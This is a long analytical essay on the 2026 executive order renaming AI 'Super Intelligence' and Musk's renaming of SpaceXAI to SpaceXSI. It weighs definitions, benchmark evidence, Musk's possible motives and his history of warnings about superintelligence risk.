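Trump disliked the word "artificial" long before he signed the order. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, traces the complaint to July 2025, when Trump said of the technology, "It's pure genius." That December he tried out "supreme intelligence". On September 19, 2026, he asked Truth Social users about "Superior", "Extreme" and "Supreme" Intelligence. The vote in which "super" beat "superior" was apparently a later round. These words are all forms of praise, and none identifies a particular kind of system.

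Trump's complaint rests on a real ambiguity. "Artificial" can mean real but made by people, as with artificial light, or imitation, as with artificial flowers. McCarthy and his colleagues were using the word in the first sense, and Trump hears the second. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, was not fond of the phrase "artificial intelligence" either, and his research group preferred "complex information processing". But in 1969 he conceded that it might be "easier to cleanse the phrase than to dispense with it", as quoted in eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026).

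This is a reasonable argument against "artificial", but it doesn't support "super" in particular. "Machine intelligence" would also avoid suggesting that the intelligence is fake, and it makes no claim about how capable the machines are.

The White House defends "super" in the opening of the order, a passage that *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* (Schwartz, 2026) discusses. The White House argues there that today's technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when the old term came into use. It also argues that these systems let people do things in science and medicine that were previously impossible, and that as they improve they represent "a new era of Super Intelligence".

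The historical part of this argument is weak, because the field's founders expected machines to do a great deal. The 1955 Dartmouth proposal listed self-improving machines and creativity among its topics. In 1958 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem within ten years. Today's systems have met such expectations, but decades late.

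The White House has a stronger argument when it says that the best systems no longer merely imitate people. But that argument is about "frontier systems", the most capable models, while the order applies the new name to everything that federal law defines as artificial intelligence. The achievements of the best systems can't justify calling all the others "super".

### Companies that used the word first

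Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with two partners in June 2024. They said it would have "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and would sell nothing else in the meantime. A year later, Meta put its AI work into a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Microsoft formed the MAI Superintelligence Team in November 2025 under Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its consumer AI business.

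These names show that the word had commercial appeal before the government adopted it. A company that names itself after its goal tells investors and recruits how ambitious it is, and people don't usually accuse it of lying for not having reached that goal yet. SpaceXSI can make the same defence, since its job advert says it "is building" Super Intelligence, which describes an aim.

The precedents, however, support reading the name only as a goal. Sutskever, Zuckerberg and Suleyman wrote "superintelligence" as one word and meant something they hoped to build. If Musk means the same, he has followed an industry custom and set his company a very high target. If he is using the administration's label, "SpaceXSI" means exactly what "SpaceXAI" meant, so the new name is accurate but no more accurate than the old one.

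The companies had already begun to use "superintelligence" more loosely before the administration did, although the administration stretched the term much further. In his letter *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), Zuckerberg presented it as something that would help each user reach personal goals. Suleyman, in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), wrote of systems that would tend to specialise in particular domains, such as medicine. A medical system that outperformed every doctor but could do little else would not meet Bostrom's definition, which requires superiority in virtually every field.

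There is also a commercial case for dropping "AI", whatever replaces it. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley who worry that public hostility to AI and data centres will slow the industry. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, had begun to call data centres "super intelligence factories". In mid-October he defended the new term in an interview with Bloomberg. SpaceX has an interest in avoiding a slowdown, since it spent $15.8 billion on AI in a single quarter.

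But the name becomes less useful to any one company as more people adopt it. Safe Superintelligence stood out in 2024 because hardly anyone else used the word. If every chatbot is called Super Intelligence, having those words in its name won't help customers distinguish SpaceX from its rivals.

### What the best systems can do

Mathematics provides the best evidence for the word "super". In November 2026 researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. It had been open since 1859 and was probably the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. A month earlier OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best solution to certain hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely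 new construction (Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*).

Moshkovitz's remark bears directly on the White House's claim, because a machine that only imitated people could not have produced a construction that no person had thought of. The range of results is also impressive. In October OpenAI posted one unreleased model's solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, notes that the model had been given about 4,000, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven, mostly from a single prompt. No human mathematician has a comparable record, so it is fair to say that in this one field the best AI greatly exceeds the best people.

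Bostrom's definition also requires breadth, and the evidence for that is mixed. One test is forecasting world events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. Matching good forecasters is impressive, but a superintelligence would beat them easily.

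Judging research is a harder test for current models. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans and 50 percent for guessing. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, and OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below chance.

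By the usual definition, superintelligence had not arrived by early December 2026. A defender of the name can fairly answer that the gap is closing fast. The professional forecasters' lead was 20 points in spring 2025 and had almost vanished a year later. A company choosing a name in October 2026 could reasonably expect it to become more accurate with time.

### Where Grok stands among its rivals

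OpenAI's mathematical results don't show that Grok deserves the word "superintelligence". The most useful evidence on that question is the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent company that combines several tests into one score. Grok 4.6 scored 61 in August (Hall, 2026, *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*), which put it near the top, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting and one point behind Anthropic's Fable 5 Max.

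SpaceX released Grok 4.7 on September 21, two weeks before Musk announced the new name. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, reports that the model comfortably beat Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on a set of legal tasks and a set of chip-design tasks. It scored below GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, on the chip-design tasks. SpaceX ran these tests itself, so they deserve less weight than an outside ranking.

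SpaceX also stressed the model's price. Grok 4.7 completed programming tasks on a test called CursorBench for an average of $4.69 each, less than GPT-5.6 Sol or Fable 5.1. The comparison favors Grok because SpaceX owns Cursor, which designed the test, and because SpaceX ran its rivals' models in versions that put quality ahead of cost.

On November 17, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, so no Grok model could have ranked higher than third. Grok 4.7 was still the company's leading text model at the start of December.

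Third place or lower in such a field is a strong position. The ranking does not show whether any of the models is superintelligent, because superintelligence is judged against human ability, but it limits what Musk can claim. Grok is almost certainly not superintelligent if the two models above it are not, and if they are, SpaceX is one of several superintelligence companies.

### A spam filter under two definitions

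An email spam filter shows how much the two meanings differ. A simple filter learns from messages that people have already sorted. Suppose 40 percent of incoming mail is spam, and the word "prize" appears in 10 percent of spam but only 0.5 percent of legitimate mail. Out of 1,000 messages, the word appears in 40 of the 400 spam messages and three of the 600 legitimate ones. A new message containing "prize" therefore has a 40 in 43 chance of being spam, or about 93 percent. If the filter's threshold is 90 percent, the message goes to the junk folder. Real filters combine many such clues, but each step is arithmetic that a patient person could do by hand.

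The filter is Super Intelligence under the order because it meets every part of the definition, which comes from a 2020 statute. It is a machine-based system with an objective set by people, which is to keep junk out of the inbox. It makes a prediction about each message and decides where to put it, which changes a virtual environment, the user's mailbox. The statute also describes systems that perceive an environment, automatically turn what they perceive into a model and use the model to propose an action. The filter reads messages, builds its table of probabilities and suggests a folder.

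A cruder filter that blocks a hand-typed list of words might not meet the legal definition, since it builds no model. The legal boundary lies roughly between software that learns a little and software that does not learn.

Under Bostrom's definition, the spam filter falls far short of superintelligence. It works in one narrow domain, and even there its advantage is speed, because the recipient is the final judge of what counts as junk. It can't write a reply, explain why a message is a fraud, or do physics.

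A chess program, Grok 4.7 and a future machine that outthinks every living scientist would all count as Super Intelligence under the order. The older vocabulary reserved "superintelligence" for the last of these and used a different word for the other two.

### Where the distinction carries weight

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Steve Bannon, formerly Trump's chief strategist. The statement praises the benefits of AI tools and objects only to systems that could "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive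 tasks". If "superintelligence" had the meaning the order gives it, the proposed prohibition would also cover spam filters.

Senator Sanders's proposal of December 2026 depends on the distinction even more, because it would pause advanced AI but ban superintelligence, and a pause can end when conditions improve, while a ban is meant to last. He wants both measures in order to "control this exploding and dangerous technology", as Giella quotes him. Anyone who wants to support one measure and oppose the other has to know where advanced AI stops and superintelligence begins, and using one term for both makes that harder to discuss.

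Legislators can avoid this confusion by defining their terms in the bill. The greater risk is in ordinary conversation. Someone who knows "SI" as the government's name for the chatbot on her phone may find a call to ban superintelligence absurd. She may also conclude from the name that superintelligence already exists and has turned out to be harmless.

A small example came on November 13, when a telecommunications failure stopped flights across the United States. A reporter asked Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, whether the cause might be an "AI related error". "We call it 'SI' around here, remember," Mullin replied, adding that nothing could be ruled out. Hendrix thought Mullin was half joking. In the administration's vocabulary, he had declined to rule out a software fault, but anyone who used "superintelligence" in its older sense could take him to mean that one might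 have grounded the country's aircraft.

The word also has strong associations on both sides of the argument about AI's future. In *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’*, published by Talking Points Memo, Jason Blazakis describes one camp that expects superintelligence to bring extraordinary prosperity and another that expects disaster. The investor Marc Andreessen, who belongs to the first camp, has called AI a "universal problem solver". In the second, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building a superintelligence before solving the problem of control could lead to human extinction. Blazakis thinks that Trump has entered this dispute by adopting its central term.

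Sammons (2026), in *No, It's Not "Super Intelligence"*, calls Trump's renamings usually "relatively harmless" but thinks the name "Super Intelligence" could do wide-ranging harm. There is good reason to treat this name differently, because "superintelligence" already had another meaning. When Trump renamed the Gulf of Mexico, no other gulf was called the Gulf of America, so people could use or ignore the new name without confusing two bodies of water.

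### Experts on the term, and the defenders' replies

The historian Ronald Kline of Cornell University told AFP that "super intelligence" means "going beyond human intelligence", which is more than simulating it. On this view, the term is wrong for most of what it now covers. Jean-Pierre Dubé, who teaches marketing at the University of Chicago, also thinks the new name "mischaracterises the technology". He doubts it will win the public over and considers it "a poor choice of new brand".

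Litt (2026) raises a different objection in *Why Trump’s Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters*. He argues that the usual language already puts too much emphasis on intelligence and too little on artifice. In his view, Trump has removed "artificial," the more informative half of the old name.

Guy Zidkia, the head of mylo AI, is more sympathetic. He told Newsweek that the new term "acknowledges the direction" of a revolution already under way. But he defines superintelligence much as Bostrom does, so his argument supports a name that expresses an ambition, such as SpaceXSI, but is a weak defence of a label that government agencies must apply to existing software.

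Defenders can also point out that the order did not change the scope of federal law, so a spam filter's grander name does not subject it to new rules. This is a good answer to fears of immediate regulatory change, but critics are worried about confusion in public debate, where statutory definitions have little influence.

The best reply is that words change meaning. A "computer" was once a person who did calculations, and nobody is confused by the word now. The spelling still separates the two terms in writing, and specialists can say "artificial superintelligence" to be precise. But "computer" could change its meaning easily because the old occupation was disappearing, whereas the older meaning of "superintelligence" is becoming more useful as the technology approaches it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently used "superintelligence" when he warned about machines "1000x smarter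 and more capable than humans in every field". His company also uses "super intelligence" in its communications.

### How names change trust and fear

Experiments confirm that a technology's name affects what people think of it. In *“Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!”* (2022), Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues used different terms to describe automated decision-making systems in two studies. In the first, 397 people judged the systems' properties, and in the second, 622 people evaluated systems in particular uses. The choice of term changed how complex a system seemed and how much people trusted it. The researchers warned that anyone describing such systems could use this effect strategically.

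*Adverse impacts of revealing the presence of “Artificial Intelligence (AI)” technology in product and service descriptions* (Cicek, Gursoy and Lu, 2024) describes an experiment in which two groups read descriptions of a smart television that were identical except that one included the words "artificial intelligence". People who saw those words were less willing to buy the television. The effect also appeared for other products and services, and it was stronger for risky purchases such as medical devices. The researchers attributed it mainly to a loss of emotional trust.

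These results support part of the commercial case by suggesting that "artificial intelligence" can put customers off, but they do not show that "Super Intelligence" would do better. Cicek and colleagues compared using the term with omitting it, so the obvious lesson for a company is to leave it out and describe what the product does. Dubé expects the new name to make matters worse. If "artificial" already frightens people, he told AFP, "'super' seems like something far more worrisome".

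No published experiment appears to have tested his prediction. Researchers could easily test it by giving three groups the same description of Grok, using the term "AI", "Super Intelligence" or neither, and asking how much they trust Grok and how much it worries them.

The available polls measure which term people prefer, but people can dislike a name and still respond to it as its promoters hope. In a YouGov survey from the week of the order, which Lawler reports, 53 percent of respondents thought "artificial intelligence" was the better term and 9 percent preferred "super intelligence". Trump has nonetheless called his term "highly accepted". Most respondents had known the old term for years and the new one for about a week, so familiarity probably explains much of the gap. Even so, SpaceXSI was a poor choice in October 2026 for a company that wanted a name the public already liked.

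## The view that the rename was deference to Trump

Few people preferred the new name, and critics said Musk chose it to please Trump. Some made this charge within hours of the announcement, while most news reporters said only that the rename followed the order. The critics can point to Musk's behaviour at the White House, his history with Trump and SpaceX's dependence on the government. But Musk also likes changing names, and he knew the word "superintelligence" long before Trump took it up.

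### Reporters and commentators

The first news stories kept to the sequence of events. Reuters wrote that the rename followed Trump's push for the new term, and Chu reported much the same. Constantin's *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order* (2026) said that the change "lines up with" the order and that Musk had signed the Accord on the same day. Sunil's *Musk to rename SpaceXAI as SpaceXSI after Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ push* (2026) and Open Magazine's *Elon Musk Says SpaceXAI Will Become SpaceXSI After Trump’s AI Renaming Order* (2026) also connected the two events without saying why Musk had acted.

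Pearl (2026) made the bluntest accusation the same afternoon in *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'*. The article is more careful than its headline, which implies that Trump had demanded the change. Pearl thought it was "not at all clear" whether Trump was pressing technology executives in private.

*Why SpaceXAI Is Rebranding As SpaceXSI* (Frank, 2026) attributes the rename to a request from Trump that technology companies stop saying "artificial intelligence". This goes further than the public evidence. Trump wanted companies to use his term, and according to Pearl he seemed to believe that the industry's leaders had agreed to do so, but no request to rename a company has come to light.

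A week after the announcement, Siegler (2026) wrote in *SIgh* that Musk's embrace of the term was "just a public show of support to the President". Siegler considers the term a test of loyalty but has some sympathy for the executives who adopt it. He argues that they have little choice because a president who feels slighted can hurt their companies and shareholders. His example is Apple's Tim Cook, who had courted Trump for years but fell out of favour after declining to join him on one foreign trip.

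Pearl, Frank and Siegler wrote three of ten English-language accounts of the rename that appeared between October 4 and October 11. This sample is too small to show how most people understood Musk's decision, but it suggests that the charge of deference was common among commentators and rare in straight news reports.

### Criticism of the industry and of the order

Much of the mockery that autumn was not about Musk in particular. *Bend the Knee* (Strange, 2026) criticizes the big technology companies as a group, and compares Trump's lunch for executives on September 29 to Count Dracula inviting the other film monsters to his castle and telling them that "Horror" had a new name. Salon's *Tech leaders embrace Trump's "super intelligence" as he calls critics "the enemy"* (2026) also treats the billionaires as a group.

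In *Wired*, Steven Levy called the episode a loyalty test that the executives had humiliated themselves to pass. According to Pearl's summary, the article was about leaders from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Google, so it is weak evidence of what Levy thought of Musk. Levy expected the executives to "do the minimum to avoid presidential ire" and wait for the next administration to drop the idea, whereas Musk did considerably more by renaming his company.

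Other writers criticised the government. *Typos and anger* (Combs, 2026) covered opposition to the order, including from California's governor. Hendrix collected reactions to Markwayne Mullin's remark about "SI" during the nationwide halt to flights, among them a Bluesky user's joke about Trump's "preferred computer pronoun". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* has Musk's company in its headline but blames Washington for pretending that "a terminology change is a technological strategy". None of this criticism bears on Musk's motive, since he could have liked the name even if the order was foolish.

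TechSpot doubted that the change would happen, but the October contracts showed that it did. TechSpot also compared Musk with Mark Zuckerberg, who renamed Facebook as Meta in 2021 because he believed the metaverse, a network of shared virtual worlds, was the future, which TechSpot called "Not one of his best predictions". The comparison suggests that Musk, too, had named a company after a passing enthusiasm.

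The parallel is only partly convincing. Zuckerberg was announcing a new direction for his company, and no president had told him what to call it. SpaceX's AI unit made the same products before and after October 4. But if Musk meant superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, he too had named his company after something that did not yet exist.

### Musk and Trump since 2024

Musk endorsed Trump on July 13, 2024, shortly after a gunman tried to kill Trump at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. He then spent more than $250 million to help Trump and other Republicans win that year's elections. For about four months after the inauguration, he led the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, a White House project to cut federal spending and staff.

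Musk's alliance with Trump broke down in public on June 5, 2025. Musk had been attacking Trump's tax and spending bill because it would add to the national debt. Trump replied that the easiest way to save billions was to end Musk's government contracts and subsidies. Musk then said SpaceX would begin retiring Dragon, the spacecraft that takes NASA's astronauts to the International Space Station, but changed his mind within hours. In July he announced a new political party, which he did little to build.

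The two men made up gradually. They shook hands in September 2025 at a memorial service for the activist Charlie Kirk, and two months later Musk attended a White House dinner for Saudi Arabia's crown prince. *This Was Trump's Big Week to Take Action on AI* (Novak, 2026) reports that he and Sam Altman of OpenAI were guests at the state dinner for Xi Jinping on September 24, 2026. Five days later, Musk returned to the White House for the lunch on Super Intelligence.

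Musk's behaviour that day is the best direct evidence of deference. Lawler reports that some of the executives who appeared with Trump kept saying "AI", but that Musk caught himself and switched to "SI". "AI" evidently still came naturally to him, but Trump had just made his preference for "SI" official at the event. Five days later, Musk announced that his company was dropping "AI" from its name.

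The 2025 quarrel between Musk and Trump can support either side. It taught Musk that Trump would threaten his contracts over a political disagreement, which gave him a reason to stay on good terms. It also showed that Musk would attack Trump publicly when he cared enough about the subject, and he apparently cared less about keeping the "A" in the company's name.

On October 8, four days after the announcement, Trump gave Musk one of the country's highest scientific honours. Siegler emphasised the timing. But the White House had probably chosen the recipients before the announcement, and they also included Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, which had not renamed itself or its AI models. The medal is better evidence that Musk was already in Trump's favour than that the new name had earned him anything.

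### What SpaceX had at stake

SpaceX depends on the federal government as a customer and regulator. *The Washington Post* calculated in February 2025 that Musk's companies had received at least $38 billion in government contracts, loans, subsidies and tax credits over about two decades, some of which went to Tesla. NASA has awarded SpaceX about $4 billion to develop a version of Starship that can land astronauts on the Moon. In April 2025 the Space Force assigned the company 28 military launches worth about $5.9 billion.

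These are large sums, but most of SpaceX's income comes from elsewhere. Musk estimated in June 2025 that NASA would provide about $1.1 billion of the company's $15.5 billion in revenue that year, or 7 percent. His estimate did not include military work.

The government also depends on SpaceX. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in July 2025 that officials had reviewed the company's contracts after the quarrel and found most of them too important to cancel. Musk's existing contracts were therefore safer than Trump's threat implied, and he had more reason to worry about decisions officials had not yet made.

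Grok's own federal deals bring in little money. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, the same limit as in its contracts with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Even the full amount would be less than 3 percent of SpaceX's AI revenue in the third quarter of 2026. In September 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for other agencies, arranged for each agency to pay 42 cents for 18 months of Grok. In December 2025 the Pentagon said it would add Grok to GenAI.mil, an AI service for about three million military and civilian staff.

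xAI asked for only 42 cents an agency, so it was seeking future business rather than immediate income. The offer runs until March 2027, so the company was approaching a renewal when Musk changed its name. But OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar offers at $1 and did not rename themselves.

The most valuable decision still open on October 4 was probably whether the Federal Communications Commission would let SpaceX launch up to one million data-centre satellites. SpaceX had applied in January 2026, and Musk gave the network as his main reason for buying xAI. Trump had chosen the commission's chairman, Brendan Carr. The commission approved up to one million satellites in November, about a month after the rename.

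Trump's family also has an interest in SpaceX. Fortune (2026) reported at the time of the merger that outside investors in SpaceX and xAI included 1789 Capital, a fund where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. People around the president therefore had a financial reason to want the company to do well, whatever Musk called its AI unit.

As a listed company, SpaceX also has to answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). On November 28 Trump wrote that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, would "soon be making that term mandatory". Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Orwellian Effort To Force A ‘Mandatory’ AI Rebrand* says, citing Bloomberg, that the agency could argue that companies mislead investors by using other words, or open inquiries into those whose filings don't adopt the term. Trump made this threat eight weeks after Musk's announcement, so it can't have caused the rename. If the SEC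 acts, SpaceX will have less to change than most companies.

This gives Musk a motive, but the timing alone does not show an exchange of favours. SpaceX has so much business in Washington that some favourable decision was likely to follow within weeks of almost anything Musk did. Carr had also publicly welcomed the satellite application in February, long before the name was an issue. Evidence of an exchange would be a message, a witness or a decision that officials reversed without another good reason, and none has emerged.

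Deference does not require an exchange, since people often flatter a powerful person only in the hope of staying on good terms. The rename was an easy way to do that, and Trump was likely to notice it.

### Testing the explanations

If Musk was deferring to Trump, we would expect him to have used "AI" until Trump objected, then switched to Trump's version of the term where Trump could see. His actions fit this. He called his company xAI in 2023 and SpaceXAI in July 2026, corrected himself at the White House on September 29, and chose the two-word name and the initials that the order prescribes.

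Deference explains less well how far Musk went. Unnamed company representatives told Lawler that their firms planned to say "SI" when meeting the president or working with the federal government, and some did not expect the term to spread beyond that. Musk put the term in the contract of everyone who uses Grok. He probably also announced the name before Trump's post about "the enemy". This looks more like the eager support that Siegler describes than the surrender in Pearl's headline.

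Branding is a weaker explanation. Companies usually prepare for a commercial name change, as SpaceX did in May but apparently not in October. Investors hardly reacted. According to Sunil, the shares were up 0.3 percent before the market opened on Monday, and their 7.4 percent rise on Friday had come before the announcement. Other companies had shown since 2024 that "superintelligence" had commercial appeal, but SpaceX passed over the word in July. That appeal may have made the change easier for Musk to accept, but it doesn't explain why he made it that week.

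Musk's liking for jokes and new names explains very well why he announced the rename in an offhand exchange on October 4. He called his tunnelling business the Boring Company, and DOGE shares its name with an internet meme about a dog. In July 2023 he replaced the Twitter name with X over a few days, giving up one of the best-known brands on the internet. Siegler wondered whether Musk only wanted to make an "SXSI" joke, presumably a play on SXSW, the festival in Austin.

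But Musk had been attached to the letter X for decades when he renamed Twitter. He co-founded an online bank called X.com in 1999 and bought the web address back in 2017. There is no record of a similar attachment to "SI" before Trump promoted the term. A joke also would not require a new legal name for the company that signs Grok's contracts, although Musk has gone to great lengths for jokes before.

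The last possibility is that he sincerely prefers the term. The best evidence is a post that most reports left out. After writing that SI was better, Musk replied to himself, "It always was", and added the cover of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, as Pearl noted. He recommended the book on Twitter in 2014, so his interest in the concept is certainly older than Trump's.

However, Musk could have named an AI company after superintelligence in 2023 and again in the first half of 2026, and he chose "AI" both times, which is evidence against a long-standing preference for the word. The new company name also follows the government's spelling, not the book's. Trump may have persuaded him. A preference formed in September 2026 would fit the dates as well as deference does, and Musk's public statements don't show which explanation is right.

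Whether Musk keeps the name may also help show why he chose it. If he chose it to please Trump, he will have little reason to keep it after another quarrel or after Trump leaves office in January 2029. If he likes the name for its own sake, he should keep it. His habit of renaming things will make either result harder to interpret.

### How other companies used the term

The other companies whose leaders signed the Accord had many of the same reasons to please Trump, so their choices help show how much pressure there was. Jensen Huang of Nvidia was the most enthusiastic in public. He used Trump's term repeatedly in a White House panel on September 29, and when he said "AI" at one point, he told the audience, "I am going to get good at this." Siegler joked that Huang might never say "AI" in public again while Trump is president. Nvidia kept its name, which contains neither term.

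Adjusting was easiest for Meta because Zuckerberg had been using "superintelligence" for more than a year. But TechSpot noted on October 5 that he had not renamed the company's assistant, Meta AI, as Meta SI.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not change their names. OpenAI is the most useful comparison because it is the only one of the three with "AI" in its name, and it kept that name despite having its own federal business and regulatory worries. Anthropic and Google could avoid the question of renaming, since the names Claude and Gemini don't refer to intelligence.

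Some companies outside the Accord went further than most of its signatories. By October 11, according to Siegler, the business software company Salesforce had changed the name "AIforce" to "SIforce" and introduced a new logo. This is the closest parallel to the SpaceXSI rename. Satya Nadella of Microsoft used "Super Intelligence" four times in a post of about 500 words, including the title, and never used "AI". Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, told Fox News, "I do like SI."

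These responses suggest that executives felt some pressure to use the term but could choose how far to adopt it. OpenAI's example shows that Musk could have kept the name SpaceXAI and said "SI" in Trump's presence.

### The "Gulf of America" precedent

Companies had faced a similar choice in early 2025, when Trump ordered the government to call the Gulf of Mexico the Gulf of America. That February, Google Maps adopted the new name for users in the United States, kept "Gulf of Mexico" for users in Mexico, and showed both names in most other countries. Google said it follows official government sources for place names. Apple made the change on its maps a day later. One of Lawler's sources recalled that many but not all oil executives also used the new name inside and outside their companies. Oil producers lease their drilling areas in the gulf from the federal government, so they too had a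 reason to avoid annoying it.

Google could satisfy Trump in one country without imposing his choice on others, and it could point to a policy that predated his order. Musk had no such policy to cite, because there is no official register of the words companies use for their technology. His unit also has a single name, so customers in Mexico City and Paris sign up with SpaceX Super Intelligence, as Americans do.

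Trump's political allies adopted his new name for the gulf much faster than his term for AI. Kimmins (2026), in *Trump’s Bizarre Renaming Crusade Hits Humiliating Snag*, relays a *Washington Post* analysis of what Republican politicians wrote online. Almost all of them used "Gulf of America" after Trump renamed the gulf, but only one in 12 of their posts about AI since the September order has used his term. Habit probably explains much of the difference. A politician may mention the gulf a few times a year, but "AI" comes up every day, and voters know what it means.

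The count makes Musk's decision look more deliberate. Republican politicians need Trump's goodwill at least as much as Musk does, and most of them kept saying "AI" without apparent penalty. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, whose state borders the gulf, was quick to call it the Gulf of America, but he was still saying "AI" on a podcast in mid-November.

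## The view that the name contradicts Musk's warnings

Musk has warned since 2014 that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and in October 2026 he named a company after it. By then he had been building increasingly capable AI under other names for three years, and he had given his reasons. The apparent contradiction between the name and his warnings is therefore part of an older argument about whether his actions match his words.

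### From Bostrom's book to the governors

Musk was using the word "superintelligence" as a warning twelve years before he put it in a company's name. In early August 2014, he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that people needed to be "super careful with AI", which was "Potentially more dangerous than nukes". A day later he wrote that he hoped humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed.

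That October, at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he guessed that AI was humanity's biggest existential threat. An existential threat is one that could cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon," he said, and he made fun of the character in stories about summoning demons who is sure he can control the demon.

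In January 2015 Musk also gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial, and the institute used much of it to fund 37 research projects that summer. In December he and Sam Altman became the first co-chairs of OpenAI, a nonprofit laboratory. Musk, who gave OpenAI about $38 million, has often said that he helped start it because Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, had called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about a possibly sentient AI.

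Within a year of founding OpenAI, Musk was already worried about losing the AI race as well as about its dangers. Legum (2026), in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*, quotes a 2016 email in which Musk worried that Google's DeepMind was moving too fast for OpenAI to catch up. He wrote that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move" because the "Sense of urgency is not as high". He later sought 51 percent of the shares in a new for-profit arm and left in February 2018 after Altman and Greg Brockman refused.

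In July 2017, Musk told a meeting of US governors that AI was "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization" and asked them to regulate it before disaster struck. He argued that the rules had to apply to every company at once, because otherwise shareholders would ask why their company was developing AI more slowly than its competitors. Musk's AI business has had public shareholders since June 2026.

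### The pause letter and the founding of xAI

The Future of Life Institute published an open letter dated March 22, 2023, asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose the pause if the laboratories would not agree to it quickly. Musk signed the letter, as did the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No leading laboratory is known to have paused its training.

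Critics often point out that Musk announced xAI that July, less than four months after the letter. The company's founding date is more awkward for him, because he set up xAI on March 9, 13 days before the date on the letter. He already had a company that would compete with his rivals when he asked them to pause.

He did not break the letter's terms, however. xAI presented its first model, Grok-1, in November 2023, after the six months would have ended, and the company's own tests showed it was weaker than GPT-4. A pause would still have helped xAI, which could have caught up without training anything the letter covered. This gave Musk a selfish reason to sign, but he had held the view behind the letter for almost nine years.

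xAI's stated goal was "to understand the true nature of the universe". Musk presented this as a safety plan. In an interview that April he said an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to annihilate humans, because they are an interesting part of it. The idea is that a curious machine would want to keep humanity around. But people find many things interesting and still treat them badly, as laboratory mice could testify, so the theory needs more than curiosity to work.

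Musk explained his change of course in a talk at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, in June 2025. He said he had been slow to work on AI and humanoid robots because he didn't want to make *The Terminator* real. Then he realised that the technology was coming whether or not he took part, and he would "rather be a participant than a spectator". He had made a similar point in July 2023, saying he would pause superintelligence if he could but didn't think it realistic.

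### A California bill and the odds of catastrophe

In August 2024, Musk supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers who spent more than $100 million training an AI model to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Musk called his support "a tough call" that would upset some people. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill the following month.

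This is probably the best evidence that his concern was sincere after he had his own lab, because the law would have applied to xAI too. It would also have burdened his competitors, but they evidently didn't think it was in their interest, and xAI's position was similar to theirs.

Musk's early warnings did not include numbers. In May 2023 he called the chance of AI annihilating humanity small but not zero. In March 2024 he agreed with Geoffrey Hinton on "about 10 percent or 20 percent", and he repeated that range in October. In February 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan 20 percent. The next month, when Senator Ted Cruz asked him about killer robots on another podcast, he put the chance at 20 percent, or maybe 10, within five to ten years.

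His estimate therefore rose after 2023 and then stayed roughly level, while he became more relaxed when talking about it. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, he said AI would "most likely" be good for mankind, according to Fortune (2025). He added that even if it turned out badly, he would at least like to be alive to see it. His optimism is consistent with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, since that leaves an 80 percent chance of avoiding it, though most people would consider the risk far too high.

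### Musk's testimony against OpenAI

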